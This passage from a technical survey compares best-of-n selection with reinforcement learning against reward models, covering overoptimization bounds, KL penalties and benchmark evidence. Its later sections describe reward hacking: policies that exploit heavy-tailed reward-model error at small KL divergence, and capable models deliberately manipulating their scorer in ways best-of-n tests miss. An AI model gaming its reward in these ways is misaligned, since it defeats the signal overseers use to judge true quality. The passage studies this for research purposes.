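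Other tests support the idea that the reward model's representation matters. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialized network instead, accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, perhaps because they also reproduced it well for unfamiliar answers.

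Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n by a margin that grows like √(log n). The proof applies to a simplified model where true reward is a linear function of the answer's features, and it needs strong assumptions about how the errors arise.

### Does the best rule change when one counts wins?

Huang and colleagues' claim that best-of-n is suboptimal depends on how one measures success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge it more favorably, using the win rate, which is the chance that the returned answer is truly better than a random one from the reference policy, with ties counted as half. Block also co-wrote the two papers that propose the InferenceTimePessimism and caution methods.

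Win rate and expected true reward can rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose 99% of answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the remaining 1% have a true reward of 10. A rule that always returns an answer at the 95th percentile wins 95% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.96. A rule that returns one of the exceptional answers 20% of the time and a random ordinary one otherwise wins only about 60% of the time, but its expected true reward is 2.4.

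Sriraman and Block change the other assumptions to match.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | Win rate |
| Reward-model error | Mean squared error, ε² | Share of answer pairs ranked wrongly, δ |
| Distance to the target policy | Average of p/q | Amount by which p exceeds M·q, summed over answers |
| Best-of-n with the ideal n | Can fall short of the best rule | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

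They argue that mean squared error is an odd measure for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer wins. When people only compare pairs of answers, it is also unclear whether a numerical true reward exists. The share of wrongly ranked pairs, δ, avoids both problems. It can't replace mean squared error in the earlier theorem, though, because a small δ doesn't guarantee a small regret in expected true reward.

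Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss in win rate for best-of-n is at most n·δ plus the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds n times the reference policy's. The first term again arises because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. If 1% of ordinary pairs are ranked in the wrong order, selection can therefore make such mistakes at most n times as common. A matching lower bound shows that no selection rule does much better in the worst case.

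Since n·δ grows with n, best-of-n can still overoptimize. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n answers and picks one at random from the top n/M by score. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, it picks from the top 100. In the invented pool above, with M = 10 and many draws, 90% of its picks would be good and 10% overrated, for an expected true reward of 0.72. InferenceTimePessimism achieved less, although it has the better guarantee for expected reward. The variant's bound has M in place of n and an extra term of 1/n, so the bound improves with more draws. They prove that InferenceTimePessimism, measured by win rate, can be worse than this variant by any factor.

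The variant still requires choosing M. According to the paper that proposes it, ordinary best-of-n is likely to remain the usual choice when a large n isn't needed. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

Both theories agree on pass-or-fail tasks, where win rate and expected reward are equivalent. On other tasks, the choice between the two measures depends on what matters to the user. Win rate suits a product whose developers care only about which answer people prefer. It counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as equal losses, so it is a poor measure when rare failures can do serious harm.

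Neither theory is precise enough to set n. A reward model that orders 80% of pairs correctly has δ = 0.2, so n·δ reaches 1 at n = 5. No rule can lose more than 100% of its comparisons, so the guarantee is uninformative beyond that point, although best-of-n with such reward models often keeps improving well past n = 5. The bound for expected reward also becomes uninformative at small n. With ε = 0.3, its second term exceeds the whole range of true reward from n = 12 on.

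### When unfamiliar answers are not overrated

A novelty penalty helps only if unfamiliar answers are worse than familiar ones with the same score. Let A measure an answer's unfamiliarity, and put R, S and A on scales with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are jointly normal, the best estimate of true reward from S and A gives A a weight of

(ρ_RA − ρ_RS·ρ_SA) / (1 − ρ_SA²),

where each ρ is the correlation between the two quantities in its subscript. A negative weight calls for a penalty and a positive one for a bonus.

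Suppose the score S has a correlation of 0.5 with true reward and 0.3 with unfamiliarity A, and unfamiliarity is unrelated to true reward. The best weight on A is then negative, and selecting on S − 0.3·A raises the gain in true reward by about 5% at every n. But if unfamiliar answers are somewhat better (ρ_RA = 0.2), the best weight is slightly positive, and the same penalty lowers the gain by about 8%. A penalty matters more when a few unfamiliar answers have enormous errors, as in heavy-tailed cases, because it can then prevent the whole decline in true reward.

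The premise can fail when the reward model overrates ordinary answers. Suppose 60% of a language model's answers to a problem make the same mistake and 20% are correct. If similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.7 otherwise, a mistaken answer has an average similarity of 0.82 and a correct one 0.74, so regularized best-of-n adds to the mistake's advantage. Caution would have the same problem, since a predictor trained on the model's own answers learns to predict the model's usual mistakes. In the dialogue data where reward models overrated lists, about 8% of answers were lists, which is probably enough for them to count as familiar.

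Another problem is that all three methods measure familiarity by distance from the language model's usual answers, but the reward model may have learned from other models' answers. An answer typical of the language model can therefore still be new to the reward model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they use the language model's answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data.

The premise also fails when the best answers are unusual, which is often why one draws many answers. If only one answer in 1,000 solves a hard problem, InferenceTimePessimism with a largest multiplier of 15 would return a correct answer at most 1.5% of the time, however many answers it drew and however accurate the reward model was. Best-of-5,000 with an accurate reward model would return one more than 99% of the time. The same problem appears in a milder form with ArmoRM on GSM8K, where caution about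 high scores removed a good part of Mistral 7B's improvement.

Sriraman and Block's lower bound also depends on such answers. To show that no rule can do much better, they construct a small set of excellent answers that the reward model underrates. All of the loss comes from failing to return these answers, and lowering the scores of rare answers would make that failure more likely.

One can test the premise for a particular reward model with only a pool of labelled answers, by grouping answers to the same prompt by score and checking whether the unfamiliar ones in each group have lower true reward. The highest-scoring groups matter most, because best-of-n returns answers from them at large n, and the relation between unfamiliarity and quality may be different there.

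## What best-of-n shows about reinforcement learning against the same reward model

Developers also use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. Frick and colleagues say that testing each reward model by running this training is prohibitively expensive. Best-of-n needs no training, so it would be a convenient substitute if its results also held for reinforcement learning.

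### Selecting existing answers and learning new ones

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain overrated answer once in a billion attempts. Best-of-60,000, with a KL divergence of 10 nats, returns that answer at most 0.006% of the time. A trained policy could return it half the time and otherwise answer as before, with a KL divergence of

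½·log(½ / 10⁻⁹) + ½·log(½) = 9.7 nats.

The KL divergence is about the same, but the bad answer is more than 8,000 times as common.

Reinforcement learning can find a one-in-a-billion answer without drawing a billion samples, because each update changes what the policy writes next. Suppose the answer combines three habits, each of which appears in one of every 1,000 answers that already have the previous ones. Best-of-n has to draw all three in a single answer. Reinforcement learning can learn the first habit after a few thousand samples, then the second, then the third, if each one raises the score by itself.

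Small changes also add up over a long answer, because the KL divergence between two policies' answers is the sum of the divergences at each token. A shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, the same divergence as best-of-60,000. At 0.2 nats per token, the total is 40 nats, and best-of-n would need about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ samples to match it.

### The reinforcement learning law

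Gao and colleagues ran both methods in 2022 with the same gold model and the same set of proxies. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

The derivative α − β − β·log d is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at β·d. The table compares this with the best-of-n law, in which β multiplies d instead of log d. The constants are invented: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.18 for reinforcement learning.

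| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 35 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | out of reach | 1.07 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | out of reach | 0.86 |

Reinforcement learning both improves and damages answers more slowly per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n does. Under the reinforcement learning law, the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks, compared with 4 times under the best-of-n law.

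The same α fitted reward models of every size, so a larger reward model helps only by lowering β. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. In the example, lowering β from 0.18 to 0.15 moves the peak from 35 nats to 106.

Unlike the best-of-n law, the reinforcement learning law has no advance prediction to support it. It also cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this problem, but Gao and colleagues found that the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse.

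### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Doubling n adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence of best-of-n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so doubling the updates roughly quadrupled it.

Some of this extra KL divergence is unrelated to the score. If the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the trained policy opens all of them that way, this alone adds at least 4.6 nats, even if the word doesn't affect the score. Best-of-n doesn't drift this way because it changes only how often answers of each score rank appear.

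Proxy score is a fairer basis for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so it needed a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. It then peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall under best-of-n is therefore only a rough guide to where it will start to fall under reinforcement learning.

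Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not improve this trade-off. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. But the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the proxy–true gap. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did.

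### The tilted distribution as a bridge

Theory connects the two methods through the tilted distribution from soft selection, which is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. This distribution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(βS), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. This β is unrelated to the constant in the two laws.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of answers that score lower. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, at its optimum, multiplies that probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). The two rules match exactly if the score is the logarithm of the rank and 1/β = n−1, because e^((n−1)·log u) = u^(n−1). For other scores they differ by an amount that depends on how the scores are distributed.

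*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. It also compares the two numerically at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, using randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two methods never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

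*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to text in which each token can depend on earlier ones. As answers grow longer, the divergence between the two methods per token approaches

δ − β·s + log λ,

where δ is log n divided by the length of the answer and s is the winner's score per token. The last term, log λ, is the rate per token at which the average of e^(βS) grows. By the standard theory of rare events, the expression is zero when β is matched to n. However, n must grow exponentially with length to keep δ constant. At δ = 0.1, a 200-token answer already requires about 500 million samples.

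A difference that vanishes per token can still matter for a whole answer. Suppose the scores are normally distributed. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats and an average score 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The tilted distribution with the same KL divergence averages only slightly more, 2.52, but its scores are far more spread out. About 7% of its answers score more than four standard deviations above the mean, versus 0.2% for best-of-64. A reward model that fails only above that level could look sound in a best-of-64 test and still do noticeable harm in training that reached the same KL divergence.

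### Tilting a fixed pool of answers

Aouad and colleagues tested tilting alongside best-of-n in their study of how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons M. For each evaluation prompt, they took the same pool of 8,192 answers, weighted each answer in proportion to e^(βS), and calculated the weighted average of the gold scores. They varied β instead of n and recorded the peak.

The growth law with √(log M) fitted almost equally well under both methods.

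| Proxy size (parameters) | R², best-of-n | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 |

With noisy labels, the fits were slightly worse for both methods, again by similar amounts. The law therefore does not depend on the particular way best-of-n favors high scores.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trained policies. Best-of-n and tilting both favor the top-scoring answers in the same pool, so one would expect them to give similar results. Tilting can only reweight answers that the reference policy wrote, and its KL divergence can't exceed 9 nats, the value when all the weight is on one of the 8,192 answers.

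Training also differs from tilting because all prompts share the policy's parameters. If a stock phrase raises the score on some prompts, the policy may start using it on others where it doesn't. Tilting reweights the responses to each prompt separately and exactly, so it avoids both this spillover and the errors of a real training run. Aouad and colleagues call tilting an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning and leave a test with policy training to future work.

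### Why a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed error

Developers add a KL penalty so that the policy stays close to answers the reward model can score reliably. Whether this can work depends on the tails of the error. If S = R + Z and the error Z is independent of true reward R, the tilt splits into two factors:

e^(βS) = e^(βR) · e^(βZ).

Tilting then changes the distributions of R and Z separately. The average true reward never falls as β rises, and tilting the error adds KL divergence without changing true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true reward has no ceiling and the error is independent of it with tails lighter than exponential. With Laplace error of scale 1, the tilted distribution exists only for β below 1, and as β approaches 1, true reward approaches the same plateau as in best-of-n.

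With heavy-tailed error, the average of e^(βZ) is infinite for every positive β, so there is no tilted distribution and the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can exploit this. Choose a high level t and raise the share of answers with an error above t to 1/t, leaving everything else in proportion. These answers add at least 1 to the average error, because 1/t of the answers each have an error of more than t. If the original share of such answers is P(Z > t), the KL divergence is roughly

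(1/t) · log( (1/t) / P(Z > t) ).

Under heavy tails, log(1/P(Z > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the mean of Z by a fixed amount by favoring outputs with Z > t shrinks to zero as t rises. Under normal error, that divergence grows in proportion to t.

| Level t | Share of answers with error above t | KL, Student-t error (ν = 3) | KL, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
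| 10 | 10% | 0.36 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

In the last row, the Student-t policy has a very small KL divergence from the reference policy, but it makes answers with extreme errors about 900,000 times as common and raises the average error by 1.5. If true reward is sub-Gaussian, its average can change by at most σ·√(2·KL), which here is 0.16 standard deviations. A policy with a higher t and a larger share of answers with extreme errors can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero, with almost no change in true reward.

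Another theorem shows that a language model can implement such a policy token by token. The proof relies on the fact that, in the usual training setup, each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep raising both the score and the KL divergence, which might still improve true reward. They are more pessimistic about holding KL divergence fixed. Suppose training can change the quality of a policy's answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average score is high, making the exploits more extreme raises it most, and lowering answer quality can offset the KL divergence this adds.

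A bounded reward removes the problem, because no single answer can then have an enormous error. But clipping the reward to bound it causes other errors when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

The open reward models tested appeared light-tailed, so this failure may be rare in practice. The theorem still disproves the common assumption that a small KL divergence is enough to protect a policy from a faulty reward model.

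### Does a reward model that selects well also train well?

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly is the best possible scorer for best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves this and also proves that such a reward model can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

The difference arises because training uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In a simple policy that directly adjusts the log-probability of each whole answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. If two equally likely answers score 0 and 1, the gradient for the better one is 0.25. If they score 0.50 and 0.51, the order is the same, but the gradient is only 0.0025 and the policy learns very slowly. Common training software largely cancels a uniform change of scale, so this matters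 most when scores are widely spread on some prompts and close together on others.

Malik and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted best-of-16 results well across 113 reward models. They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. This was the language model that had written the best-of-16 answers. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained directly on preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

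Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the one trained with the 60.3 model, as long as the reward models came from the same model family and were trained on similar prompts. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different starting model or was trained on different prompts. This happened even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

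The best-of-16 results showed no sign of this, although the answers came from the same language model. This may be because these reward models judge the initial policy's answers well but become unreliable as training changes those answers. Malik and colleagues found the same contrast with other benchmarks, which predicted best-of-n results but not training results.

Their experiment is limited as a study of overoptimization because they report the best checkpoint from each training run, across several settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good. The results show how good a policy can get with each reward model, but they don't show how safe it is to keep training.

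Frick and colleagues compared more kinds of measurement as predictors of user votes on the nine policies. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. Measurements from best-of-32 curves, such as the highest accuracy reached and the accuracy at n = 32, predicted the votes less well. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the votes slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training exploits any weak area.

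With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the best of many measurements, so it probably overstates how well accuracy would predict new results. The training method matters too, because Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers. The original model wrote all of these answers, so the policy never received scores for the new kinds of answers it learned to write. They point out that curve measurements may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

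*APLOT* (2025) compared a new reward model with others in both best-of-n and PPO. In best-of-n, the gold score of the responses it selected rose steadily over the whole range of KL divergence. With PPO, the policy trained on it averaged 58.55 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.68 and 56.94 for two alternatives. These results are consistent with the idea that reward models that select better responses in best-of-n also train better policies, but they come from only a few reward models, and the two tests used different language models.

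Best-of-n can help rule out poor reward models before reinforcement learning, but it is much less useful for choosing among good ones, especially when they come from different model families.

### Faults that appear before and after training

If true reward falls among the highest-ranked answers in a best-of-n test, the reward model overrates something that the reference policy already writes. Reinforcement learning starts from the same policy and rewards the same answers, so this is a good reason to fix the reward model before training. If true reward keeps rising, that is much weaker evidence that the reward model is safe to train against, because the test covers only answers that the reference policy gives often enough to appear among the samples.

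The KL divergence at which best-of-n peaks is not a safe limit for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Frick and colleagues chose pools of 32 answers partly because they believed this would give a KL divergence similar to PPO's. But best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats, and Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggest that PPO goes much further.

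The reward model can also affect how far the policy moves. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy's gold score rose steadily when it was trained with PPO against a reward model that had learned from clean preference labels. When the labels were noisy, the gold score fell late in training and the policy ended up further from the reference policy. In comparisons of answers, the policy from the clean-label run had a win rate of 74.3%, and the one from the noisy-label run had 48.7%.

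Some reward model faults become visible only when training makes the answers that trigger them common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If the reference policy apologizes in one answer out of 1,000, only 1.6% of the sets of 16 samples used in best-of-16 will include an apology. A trained policy can learn to apologize in every answer, which requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the reference policy.

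One way to look for such faults is to repeat the best-of-n test during training, using answers from the current policy instead of the original one. But the result may change for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a decline in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning with an answer checker. Training may have made the answers less varied, leaving fewer real alternatives to choose from.

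Best-of-n also provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation of the scorer. Gao and colleagues set this possibility aside because their policies, with at most six billion parameters, seemed too weak for it. Current frontier models are far more capable and can reason about how their work will be scored, so weakness is no longer a good reason to exclude it.

During a best-of-n test, the model is frozen and gets no feedback from the scorer, so it cannot learn which manipulations work. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards every manipulation that succeeds. Best-of-n could also miss manipulation the model already uses. If every candidate contains the same trick and gains the same number of points from it, the ranking is the same as it would be without the trick, and so is the test result.
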